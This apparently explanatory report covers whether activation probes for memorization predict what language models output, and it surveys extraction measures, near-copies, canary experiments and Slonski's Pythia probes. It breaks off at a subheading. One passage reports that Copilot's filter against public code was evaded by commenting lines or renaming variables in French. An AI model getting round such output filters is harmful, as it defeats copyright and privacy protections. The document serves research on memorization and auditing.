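# Do memorization probes predict what a language model outputs?

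## Probes, outputs and what it means for one to predict the other

Large language models can recite some of their training text word for word. Typical examples are well-known speeches, Bible passages, software licences and website disclaimers. Researchers usually test for this memorization by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. They can also record the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one part of the network to the next, while it processes a passage. They then train a small classifier on these activations to tell memorized text from other text. This classifier is called an activation probe, or probe for short.

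The probe's score and the model's output are separate measurements and can disagree. Almost all the evidence on how often they disagree comes from open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, because probing needs the model's activations and the interfaces of large commercial models usually return only text and a few token probabilities.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models follow the transformer design, in which each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the prompt, and a feedforward block then processes the vector at each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the existing vector.

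*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream is a channel between layers and does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's width runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly use a fairly small share of that width, which leaves the rest free for whatever the layers pass to one another. Most memorization probes take the residual stream as their input.

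After the last layer, the model has to turn the vector at the final position into a prediction. This step is the readout, for which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

p = softmax(LN(h) · U)

Here h is the final state of the residual stream, LN is a normalization that rescales it, and U is the unembedding matrix, with one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by U produces one raw score, or logit, per token. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. To write text, the model takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

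An output measure is any score of memorization that researchers compute from these probabilities or from the generated text. The simplest is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p(true token)

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its loss is the sum of their losses. Researchers generally report the mean per token. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports a mean loss of 0.15 nats on memorized speeches in Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. That corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for each correct token.

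Low loss alone doesn't establish memorization, though. A model also predicts the end of a stock phrase, or a sentence it can copy from earlier in the prompt, with near certainty. Slonski turned to the activations because they might distinguish these cases from memorization where the loss cannot.

### The linear probe

The idea of a linear probe is older than the language models in question. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached simple classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks to see how well each layer's activations separated the classes. They compared the probes to thermometers, since a probe takes a reading and has no influence on the network. With only two classes, such as memorized and not memorized, their classifier reduces to a logistic function of a weighted sum:

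score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations at one layer, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far the activations lie along it. Differences at right angles to that direction don't change the score.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers run two sets of labelled text through the model and store the activations. They then adjust the probe's weights until it assigns high probability to the right labels, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Finally, they test the probe on text it wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of labels without learning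 anything general. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, make the test stricter by holding out whole passages. They pair memorized texts, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, with paraphrases that the model can't recite, then train on all pairs but one and test on the remaining pair. Learning the wording of particular licences therefore doesn't help the probe classify a new one.

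Probe designs vary within this scheme. Slonski scores every token separately, while Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, average the activations over a whole text and give it one score. Some probes have an extra layer, so they aren't linear. The meaning of "probe" also varies. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) uses it for both the average loss on a canary (an artificial secret string that researchers plant in the training data) and a check on whether the model writes the string out. In this report, those are output measures, and "probe" refers only to methods that read activations.

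Many papers evaluate their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold for calling something positive is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose three memorized passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other passages score 0.6 and 0.2. The memorized passage scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't show where to set a threshold, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still misclassify many texts at the chosen threshold.

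### Three things called memorization

Papers on memorization may be about any of three facts. The first is membership, which means that the text was in the training data. The second is that the model can reproduce the text. Researchers judge this by comparing generated text with the original or by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to the original, and they don't all use the same cutoff. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) treats these two approaches as complementary. The third is that a probe can use the model's activations to distinguish the text from text the model has not memorized.

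Whether a text was in a model's training data is a poor predictor of whether the model will reproduce it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on known subsets of a web corpus, so they knew which texts each model was trained on. Their membership inference attack compares a target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models, some trained with that text and some without. Its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. They observed no correlation between the success of this attack and the success of extracting training text. Reproducing a text does not prove that the model was trained on it either, since a model can correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers that was not in its training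 data.

The labels determine which of these facts a probe learns to predict. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues label texts by membership, so a high AUROC in their experiments doesn't show whether the model could reproduce any of the texts. Slonski began with 100 samples on which Pythia 1B predicted the right tokens with very high confidence, and matched each with an unmemorized sample of similar style. Rupa and Andy chose most of their memorized passages by a threshold on the model's average log-probability. In these last two studies, the labels come partly from the model's output, so the probe's score and the loss agree to some extent by construction.

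Even so, the architecture doesn't guarantee that a trace of memorization in the activations will affect the text. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the unembedding matrix can also be seen as a probe whose classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. It and a memorization probe are then both linear functions of activations, with different weights. Leaving normalization aside, adding a small vector d to the final activations changes the probe's z by the dot product of d with the probe's weights, and each token's logit by the dot product of d with that token's column of U. The probe's z can change a lot while the token probabilities barely change, because the changes in the logits can be small or nearly equal, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the softmax. A probe in a middle layer is even further from the output, because every later layer can amplify, cancel or leave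 unused what the probe detects.

The residual stream can hold a lot of information that never reaches the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models of about 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked whether a certain object was present. The models replied "yes" or "no", which carries a single bit. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly every property of the scene almost perfectly, including the colours and the number of background objects, which the question never mentioned. The logits for "yes" and "no" held mainly information relevant to the answer, but the researchers could recover more of the scene as they included more of the other logits. This suggests that a memorization probe might not match the generated text but still match a finer measure of the output.

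### Four meanings of "predict"

"The probe predicts the output" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The weakest sense of prediction is agreement on ordinary text: across many unaltered passages, the ones with high probe scores are also the ones the model predicts well or can complete. To check this, researchers run the model on a collection of text, record the probe score and output measure for each passage, and compute a correlation or an AUROC. The experiment is easy to run because nothing is altered, but for the same reason its results are limited. The score and the output could both depend on something else, such as how formulaic the passage is.

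In a stronger sense, a probe predicts the output if its score and the output change together when the prompt changes. Slonski altered the prompts for the same speeches by attributing them to the wrong source, placing them in the middle of an unrelated book and inserting a full stop after every word. If the model stops reciting the passage under such a change, the score of a probe that predicts the output should fall too. Testing this requires recording both the score and the output for the same altered prompts. A study that measures only whether the model still completes the passage shows how fragile recitation is, but not how the probe responds.

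Prediction can also mean control, where changing what the probe reads changes the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a main limitation of probing: the probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found. To test for control, researchers edit the activations mid-computation, for instance by removing their component along the probe's direction, then let the remaining layers run and measure the loss. Earlier work on grammar gave opposite answers. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted activations using a probe for singular and plural, and that the language model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech, and found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's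 performance even when a probe could read it easily.

The last meaning is that the probe's score and the model's output still change together when the model is trained further. This training is often unlearning, which is meant to stop a model from producing particular text. Further training may shift the activations so that the old probe no longer fits them, and its score can then drop even though the information is still there. A new probe, fitted to the altered model, tests whether the information is still readable, but not whether the old probe is still reliable. Rupa and Andy fit new probes.

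A dissociation occurs when the same change moves the probe score and the output measure differently. It counts against the claim the experiment tested, but a probe that fails after unlearning may still sort ordinary text quite well.

The meaning that matters depends on how the probe is used. A company that wants to block copied passages before they reach a user could run a probe during generation with little extra compute. Because users write all sorts of prompts, the probe's score has to follow the output when the prompt changes, not just agree with it on ordinary text. Slonski proposes using probes to separate recall from real ability when checking whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. Agreement on unaltered questions may be enough here, provided that the probe detects memorization and not the style of the questions.

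People who check whether a developer has removed data from a model rely on the last meaning, and for them a disagreement between the probe and the output can be a finding. Rupa and Andy consider an outside auditor with access to the model's weights and activations. If the model no longer outputs a passage but a new probe still detects it, the auditor has grounds to doubt that the data is gone, but doesn't yet know whether anyone could extract the text. Rupa and Andy suggest combining the probe with extraction tests to estimate the risk.

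## How reproduction of training text is scored, and where the scores disagree

To test whether a probe predicts a model's output, researchers must decide how to score that output. Most studies prompt the model with the opening of a training text, which they call the prefix, and call the true continuation the suffix. Choosing whether to score generated text or probabilities, and whether to accept near-copies, can change which texts count as memorized and even which of two models appears to memorize more. Tests of whether a model leaks training text without such a prompt are a separate matter.

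### Greedy extraction

In greedy decoding, the model takes its most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding when prompted with the k tokens that come directly before it somewhere in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

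Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, put the lengths into the name. They call a training sequence s of n tokens (n, k)-memorized if the model, given the first k tokens, reproduces all the others:

greedy(s₁ … sₖ) = sₖ₊₁ … sₙ

Prefix and suffix lengths vary between studies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses 32 tokens for each, so its memorized texts are (64, 32)-memorized. A longer prefix makes reproduction easier and a longer suffix makes it harder, so memorization rates from studies with different lengths aren't directly comparable. The same paper also gives partial credit through a memorization score, the share of suffix positions where the generated token is correct. A continuation with 31 of 32 tokens correct scores 0.97 but fails the exact test. However, one extra token near the start shifts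 everything after it and can bring the partial score of a near-perfect copy close to zero.

Greedy extraction takes little compute, but choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely text overall. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show this in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* with a 50-token suffix in Pythia 12B. The model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens but second for the 37th, so greedy decoding chose a different token there and never returned to the original text. If it had chosen the correct token, it would have reproduced the whole suffix, because every later token ranked first. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, the probability of generating the exact suffix was 16.2%.

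### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues therefore score a text by the probability of its suffix, whether or not a particular run produces it. This is the product of the probabilities of the suffix tokens, each given the true tokens before it:

p_z = p(sₖ₊₁ | s₁ … sₖ) × … × p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

Computing it requires no sampling, because a single pass over the full text gives every factor. The probability then determines how many attempts someone would need. Their term is (n, p)-discoverable extraction, where n is now the number of attempts and not the length of a text. A text qualifies if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more:

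1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

With p_z at 16.2%, a user would need about six attempts on average to get an exact copy, and 17 for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

The result depends on how the model samples. Hayes and colleagues mostly use top-k sampling with k = 40, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Without that adjustment, p_z is the exponential of minus the total loss on the suffix, so probabilistic extraction and loss are the same measurement on different scales. Greedy extraction depends instead on which token ranks first at each step.

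Greedy decoding and sampling can give opposite results on the same text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026), which studies extraction when other text precedes the prefix, counts a 32-token suffix as extractable if its log-probability is above −16. If a suffix is right at that threshold and the loss is spread evenly, each token has a loss of 16/32 = 0.5 nats and therefore a probability of e^−0.5, or about 0.61. No competing token can have a probability above 0.39, so the true token always ranks first and greedy decoding reproduces the suffix. But sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, produces it with probability e^−16, or about once in nine million runs.

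Now suppose that 31 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining one has 0.3, while a competing token at that position has 0.6. Greedy decoding picks the competitor and fails to reproduce the suffix, but sampling produces it exactly in 0.99³¹ × 0.3, or about 22%, of runs. This suffix is about two million times as likely to appear in a sample as the earlier one, which greedy decoding does reproduce. The total log-probability also doesn't determine the greedy result. If all 16 nats of the earlier suffix fell on one token instead of being spread evenly, greedy decoding would fail at that token.

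The scores disagree in the same way on real texts. Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With top-k sampling, the rate levelled off at 9.04% as they allowed more attempts, nearly seven times the greedy rate. But greedy extraction can also overstate the risk when few attempts are allowed. When they required an exact copy to be almost certain (p = 0.999), the sampling rate approached the greedy rate only after more than 169 attempts. At p = 0.5, it took more than 17.

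The models even ranked differently under the greedy and sampling rates. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text, but for the same required probability, GPT-Neo had the higher sampling rate at every number of attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses the same measure but leaves out the number of attempts and compares p_z directly across texts and models.

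### Near-copies

Exact matching misses text that a reader would recognise as the same. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* with a filter against exact copying. Whenever a model's next token would complete a sequence of a set length from the training data, the filter forced a different token. The models still produced close paraphrases, with misspellings, altered punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

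Ippolito and colleagues found a similar gap in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. With the option on, Copilot wouldn't complete a famous function from the video game Quake unless the prompt marked each line as a comment or gave the variables French names. To count near-copies, they used BLEU, a measure of word overlap developed for machine translation, with a cutoff of 0.75. This method found up to twice as many memorized texts as exact matching. They chose the cutoff by looking at examples, and warned that it could both overcount and undercount memorized texts.

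Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, combine near-copies with probabilistic extraction. They add up the probabilities of all continuations v that lie within a distance ε of the true suffix s:

p_near = sum of p(v | prefix) over all v with dist(v, s) ≤ ε

The distance is either the number of positions where the tokens differ (Hamming distance) or the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other (Levenshtein distance). When ε = 0, only the exact suffix counts, so the formula gives p_z again.

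A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how counting near-copies can change the score for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. The exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, but greedy decoding produced a slightly different text. The probability of generating either the exact suffix or one of two near-copies, including the greedy text, was at least 0.3579. Exact greedy extraction therefore counts the passage as not memorized, even though the model produces it or a near-copy in more than a third of samples.

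The sum is hard to compute because it has so many terms. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the original in at most two positions. Estimating a probability of 0.001 reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 samples per text. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which at each step extends each partial continuation with its 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. They then add up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound, since the search may have dropped other near-copies, and computing it takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

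For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 2.57% of sequences reached a near-copy probability of 0.001, compared with 1.42% when only exact copies counted. Some texts had an exact-copy probability of 0 but a near-copy probability above 0.85, so an exact measure would give them the same score as texts the model had never seen.

### Exact copies of text the model never saw

Exact reproduction can also suggest memorization of a text that wasn't in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected the 50-token training sequences that the model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted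 sequences exactly.

The texts survived largely because the deletion missed near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had come up with a distinctive text on its own.

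They also showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned models on many damaged copies of a recent text, replacing tokens at random so that no copy contained a long stretch of the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the text exactly from copies with half of their tokens replaced. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the finding while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the sequences in the experiment word for word without having seen any of them in that form. This rate applies to sequences in a test of this effect, not to unseen text in general.

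Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that extraction is still reliable evidence of memorization. In their view, a model that has seen near-duplicates of a text has effectively seen the text. Their test is whether the model gives the text a higher probability than similar text that it can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. For 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% estimated from the later ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

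The same comparison also finds memorized text that is too improbable to obtain by sampling. Cooper and colleagues scored overlapping 50-token suffixes from *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B, and used a later book by the same author to estimate how predictable such prose is. After removing quotations from older sources, they found that suffixes covering 68.5% of the novel had a higher probability than anything in the later book. But the highest probability in the later book was only about 10⁻²¹. Producing a text with that probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for 95% confidence, and only 12.3% of the novel was extractable within 100,000 attempts.

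The threshold looks much less extreme when expressed as loss, since a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is a mean loss of about 0.97 nats per token. A probe could therefore respond to a real trace of memorization in a passage that fails every practical extraction test, and that trace would still be measurable in the output probabilities.

### Three disagreements over planted secrets

With natural text, researchers often can't tell exactly which tokens a model had to memorize. Canaries avoid this problem because their secret part is random and its position is known. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li used canaries to compare three output measures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text.

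Fan, Zhuang and Li planted 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries. The prompt for each text canary asked for the label of a numbered sample and came with a plain grey image, while the image canaries used screenshots. In both sets, the answer contained a fixed marker, a secret of 16 random hexadecimal characters, and the word END. They trained the model until it recited all 40, and also prepared a version with less training on the image canaries that recited none. They then fine-tuned both models further on data without canaries and measured the change.

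One measure was the mean loss on the first 20 tokens of the answer. For text canaries, these comprised 10 tokens of introductory wording, the marker and only 9 of the 13 tokens of the secret. They compared this with the mean loss on the whole secret and with exact recall, the share of canaries that the model wrote out correctly by greedy decoding. In three cases the measures disagreed:

| Case | Further training data | Change in 20-token loss (nats) | Change in secret loss (nats) | Exact recall, before and after |
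|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failure (text canaries) | Screenshot tasks | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| False alarm (text canaries) | Refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ambiguous drop (undertrained image canaries) | Screenshot tasks | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0.00, 0.00 |

In the missed failure, the loss rose almost entirely on the last token of the secret, which was outside the 20-token window. The mean loss on that token reached about 0.119 nats, while the tokens before it stayed within about 0.0001 of their earlier values. The model failed in 7 of 60 greedy runs (20 canaries with three random seeds each), all on the same three canaries, and always by getting the last one or two characters wrong. With 15 random samples added to each greedy run, the correct secret appeared in 58 of the 60 cases. The two tests of exact recall gave different impressions because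 the model had mostly retained the secrets, but its top choice for the last token was sometimes wrong.

The false alarm came from the introductory wording. The loss on those 10 tokens rose by 0.0297 nats on average, which adds about 0.0149 (10 × 0.0297 / 20) to the 20-token mean and accounts for 99% of the total change. Fan, Zhuang and Li had stored the further training as a set of small add-on matrices. When they merged these into the model's main weights, 95% of the change on the introductory wording disappeared, and they don't claim to know why.

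In the ambiguous case, the 20-token loss fell, mostly on secret tokens within the window. This might suggest that further training had revived a partly learned secret, but the secret tokens outside the window became less likely and the loss on the whole secret rose, although one of the two uncertainty ranges for that rise included zero. The model may have learned something about the secrets, or just become better at predicting strings in that format. Testing it on decoys, such as the same secrets with their characters shuffled, could have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't do so for this case.

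These results show that such disagreements can happen, but they don't establish how common they are. Fan, Zhuang and Li used only three random seeds and picked the cases after seeing the results. The missed failure was the only drop in recall among the 26 conditions in which the model had fully learned the canaries. Across all 34 conditions, 20-token loss and secret loss usually changed together (correlation 0.82).

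The pattern didn't clearly hold in two smaller models either. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed almost no change in the matching conditions. Llama 3.2-1B showed a different disagreement. Its loss on the secret barely changed, but exact recall was 0.37 in one condition and zero in the other two. A likely reason is that researchers compute the loss with the correct earlier tokens in place, whereas a model writing freely has to produce those tokens itself. Llama 3.2-1B's loss on the introductory wording had risen sharply, so the model could make a mistake before it reached the secret.

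### Choosing the measure for a probe

Suppose a probe gives the *Gatsby* passage a high score. That score is wrong under exact greedy extraction, because the model's greedy output differs from the original, but right under probabilistic extraction with a cutoff of 0.001. A claim that a probe does or doesn't predict the output is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the output measure. For extraction, that includes the prefix and suffix lengths, the decoding method, the cutoff and whether near-copies count.

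A yes-or-no measure also discards information that a probe might capture. Greedy extraction puts a passage that the model gets wrong only at the last token in the same class as one it has never seen. If a probe ranks the nearly reproduced passage above some fully extracted ones, its AUROC falls, even though the ranking may reflect a real difference in probability. If it does, the same ranking would raise the probe's correlation with the suffix probability.

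Probe scores and output measures can also cover different tokens. Slonski's probe scores each token, so researchers can compare each score directly with the loss on that token. A probe that averages activations over a passage is harder to compare with exact recall, because one wrong token spoils an exact copy but may hardly change the average. Some disagreement between the probe and recall is then likely even if the probe works well, just as the 20-token loss could stay flat while recall fell.

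A measure used to block copied passages has to include near-copies, since users would recognise them. The probability that a model generates a passage is more informative than a greedy test for checking whether a developer has removed it, because a passage that greedy decoding no longer produces may still appear within a few samples.

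## How well probes match the model's predictions on unaltered text

A probe that predicts a model's output should at least match that output on ordinary text. The most detailed comparison is in an early paper, from December 2024, in which Slonski trained probes on Pythia 1B. The headline accuracy of 99.9% measures how often the probes matched labels taken from one of the model's neurons, not how often they matched its output. The paper also reports a smaller but more informative check on passages where the probe and the loss disagreed.

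### From 100 samples to two million labelled tokens

Slonski found the 100 memorized samples by trying speeches, Bible passages, licences, nursery rhymes and similar texts on the model by hand. Slonski paired each memorized speech with an unmemorized speech of about the same length.

The next step was to label individual tokens, since a model may have memorized only part of a passage. Only the last token of each word was included, because a model can predict "ffe" after "gira" by completing the word "giraffe", whether or not it has memorized the passage. Each sample contributed at most 100 tokens, so that a long text such as the US Constitution wouldn't dominate. This produced 10,000 labelled tokens, half of them memorized.

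Slonski then looked for single neurons whose activations differed between the two halves, and ranked them by Cohen's d. This is the difference between the group means divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √( ((n₁ − 1)·SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)·SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

M, SD and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of tokens in each group. Slonski's threshold for an effective separation was a d of 1, which is low. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the means sorts only 69% of tokens correctly when d is 1. Reaching 99% requires a d of about 4.7. The feedforward blocks had the largest share of neurons above the threshold, and a single neuron in layer 10 separated the groups with 99% accuracy.

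Slonski notes, however, that the size of a single neuron's activation doesn't necessarily show how strongly the model has memorized a token, so he uses a neuron only to label more data for training probes. After manual and automated tests, he chose neuron 1857 in the feedforward block of layer 10. The larger dataset contained 200,000 documents (about 400 million tokens) from SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, excluding its GitHub code.

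Slonski counted a run of at least 10 tokens as memorized if the neuron's activation stayed on the memorized side of a threshold throughout, and as unmemorized if it stayed on the other side. Slonski set aside runs that met the condition for memorized text but had a mean loss above 2 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability below 14%. The result was one million tokens of each kind.

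The probes trained on these tokens were either linear or had one extra layer. Their accuracy on held-out tokens was already very high at layer 3 of 16, and reached 99.9%.

### What the 99.9% measures

The labels for the held-out tokens also came from neuron 1857, so a probe that matches that neuron on every token scores 100%, whatever the neuron responds to. Before its nonlinear step, a feedforward neuron computes a weighted sum of the normalized vector that enters its block. A linear probe does nearly the same calculation, so a probe on that vector could get almost every label right just by learning the neuron's weights.

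The labels also depend on the model's output. Slonski picked the original samples because the model predicted them confidently, and later set aside the runs where the neuron and the loss disagreed most. The 99.9% figure therefore leaves out the cases that would best show whether the probe follows the output.

Slonski raises a different problem, which is that a probe could do well just by recognizing the type of text. Memorized text tends to come from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the unmemorized tokens came from random documents. Slonski therefore tested the probes on a curated set in which both kinds of sample came from the same kinds of source. Accuracy stayed near 100%, which makes style a less likely explanation. But the paper doesn't describe a new way of choosing the memorized samples in this set. If Slonski again chose them because the model predicted them confidently,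 the labels in this test depend on the model's output just as the original labels did.

Near-perfect accuracy is also easy to get in small tests. Rupa and Andy trained probes to separate one memorized string from one control. The probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model because they had learned the particular tokens.

### Passages that the probe flags but the model predicts badly

The high-loss runs offer a more direct comparison with the output. In these, the probe gave a high memorization score although the mean loss was above 2 nats. Slonski read 1,000 of them and sorted them into four groups:

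| Group | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Few large losses | 79.2% | Mostly memorized text with a few badly predicted tokens, often a template with a changing name |
| Calls to action | 10.6% | Short stock phrases, such as "Click here to..." |
| Disclaimers | 7.4% | Short notices, such as the terms a user accepts by clicking |
| Others | 2.8% | Unusual passages that Slonski couldn't explain |

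In the largest group, the disagreement comes mostly from averaging the loss over tokens. Suppose many websites use the same 20-token notice, and four of the tokens give the name of the business. If the loss is 0.1 nats on each of the 16 fixed tokens and 10 nats on each of the four name tokens, the mean is 2.08 nats, even though the model predicts most of the notice almost perfectly. Slonski counts such passages as memorized, which is reasonable for the fixed text. Exact greedy extraction would still fail on the name, so a high probe score doesn't mean the model can reproduce the whole passage.

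The calls to action and disclaimers make up 18% of the sample, and Slonski considers them real errors. The model predicted these phrases poorly and hadn't memorized them in the usual sense. Slonski suggests that the probe flagged them because they closely resemble one another in wording and structure. The neurons that separated memorized from unmemorized text also misclassified them, so Slonski concludes that the probes aren't at fault. That is true if the probes are only meant to match the neurons, but the errors still count against them as predictors of the model's output.

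The paper doesn't report how many flagged passages had a loss above 2, so these percentages show the kinds of disagreement but not how often the probe and the model disagree. Slonski also looked for the opposite error in passages with a mean loss below 1 that neither this probe nor a second one for repeated text had flagged. All of them were memorized, repeated, or predictable in some other known way, which Slonski takes as a sign that the probes miss little. This conclusion depends on one researcher's judgement of why the model predicted each passage well.

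### Training the probe on the loss

To reduce the false alarms, Slonski trained new probes to give a graded score. Unmemorized tokens kept the label 0, however well the model predicted them. Memorized tokens received a label that falls as the loss rises:

label = (1 − min(loss, 2) / 2)²

A loss of 0.1 nats gives a label of 0.90, a loss of 0.5 gives 0.56, a loss of 1 gives 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.27 on tokens that the first probe had wrongly flagged, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 on tokens it had correctly flagged. The first probe had hardly distinguished the two groups, and the gap between them grew from 0.03 to 0.55.

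The activations therefore contain information about how well the model will predict a memorized token, and researchers can extract it by training a probe on the loss. A probe trained only to separate memorized from unmemorized text may not use that information. The new probe agrees better with the loss partly because its labels came from the loss. Slonski reports only averages, which don't show how many individual tokens the new probe still gets wrong.

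A probe that reads the activations at one position can't measure the loss on the next token. The loss depends on which token follows in the text, and the activations don't contain that token. They determine the model's probabilities for the next token, so the probe can at most detect how confident the model is, and therefore how large the loss is likely to be.

### A neuron that follows certainty

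Slonski found that a single activation in the residual stream, number 1668, is lower from layer 4 onward when the model is more certain of the next token. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top token was about −0.7, so a straight-line relationship accounts for roughly half of the variation in that probability. The activation was low for memorized text, but also for repeated text, word completions and retrieved facts.

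This activation also consistently ranked at the top when Slonski compared residual-stream activations by how well they separated memorized from unmemorized tokens. The activation that best separated the two groups was therefore a general signal of certainty and not specific to memorization.

Slonski recognized this risk when choosing the labelling neuron, and added samples of repetition, factual recall and simple patterns, labelled as unmemorized. A neuron that tracked only certainty would have failed on these samples, so neuron 1857 probably responds to something narrower. But the probes on the residual stream could also read activation 1668, and most of their unmemorized training tokens were probably ordinary web text that the model predicts less confidently. If so, certainty would have helped the probes fit the labels. Slonski acknowledges that the probes may capture processes other than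 memorization and repetition.

On text the model can recite, its certainty and its loss measure almost the same thing. If greedy decoding reproduces a passage exactly, the correct token is the model's top token at every position, so the loss depends only on the top token's probability. Any probe that tracks certainty will therefore also track the loss. Certainty and loss diverge only where the model confidently predicts the wrong token.

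### Probes trained on other labels

Earlier in 2024, Patel and Wang, in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, trained probes to detect when a model was regurgitating training data. Compared with text classifiers, which use only the text, the probes needed fewer examples and fewer parameters, and generalized better in a wide range of tests. This makes it less likely that the probes relied only on the style of the text, since a text classifier can detect style too. It doesn't rule out that they relied on the model's confidence, because text classifiers have no access to the model's activations or probabilities.

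Patel and Wang also built a filter that uses rejection sampling, which discards unwanted outputs and draws new ones. The filter reduced memorized completions, so the probe was useful on text the model had generated.

#### Comparing the model with a less exposed one

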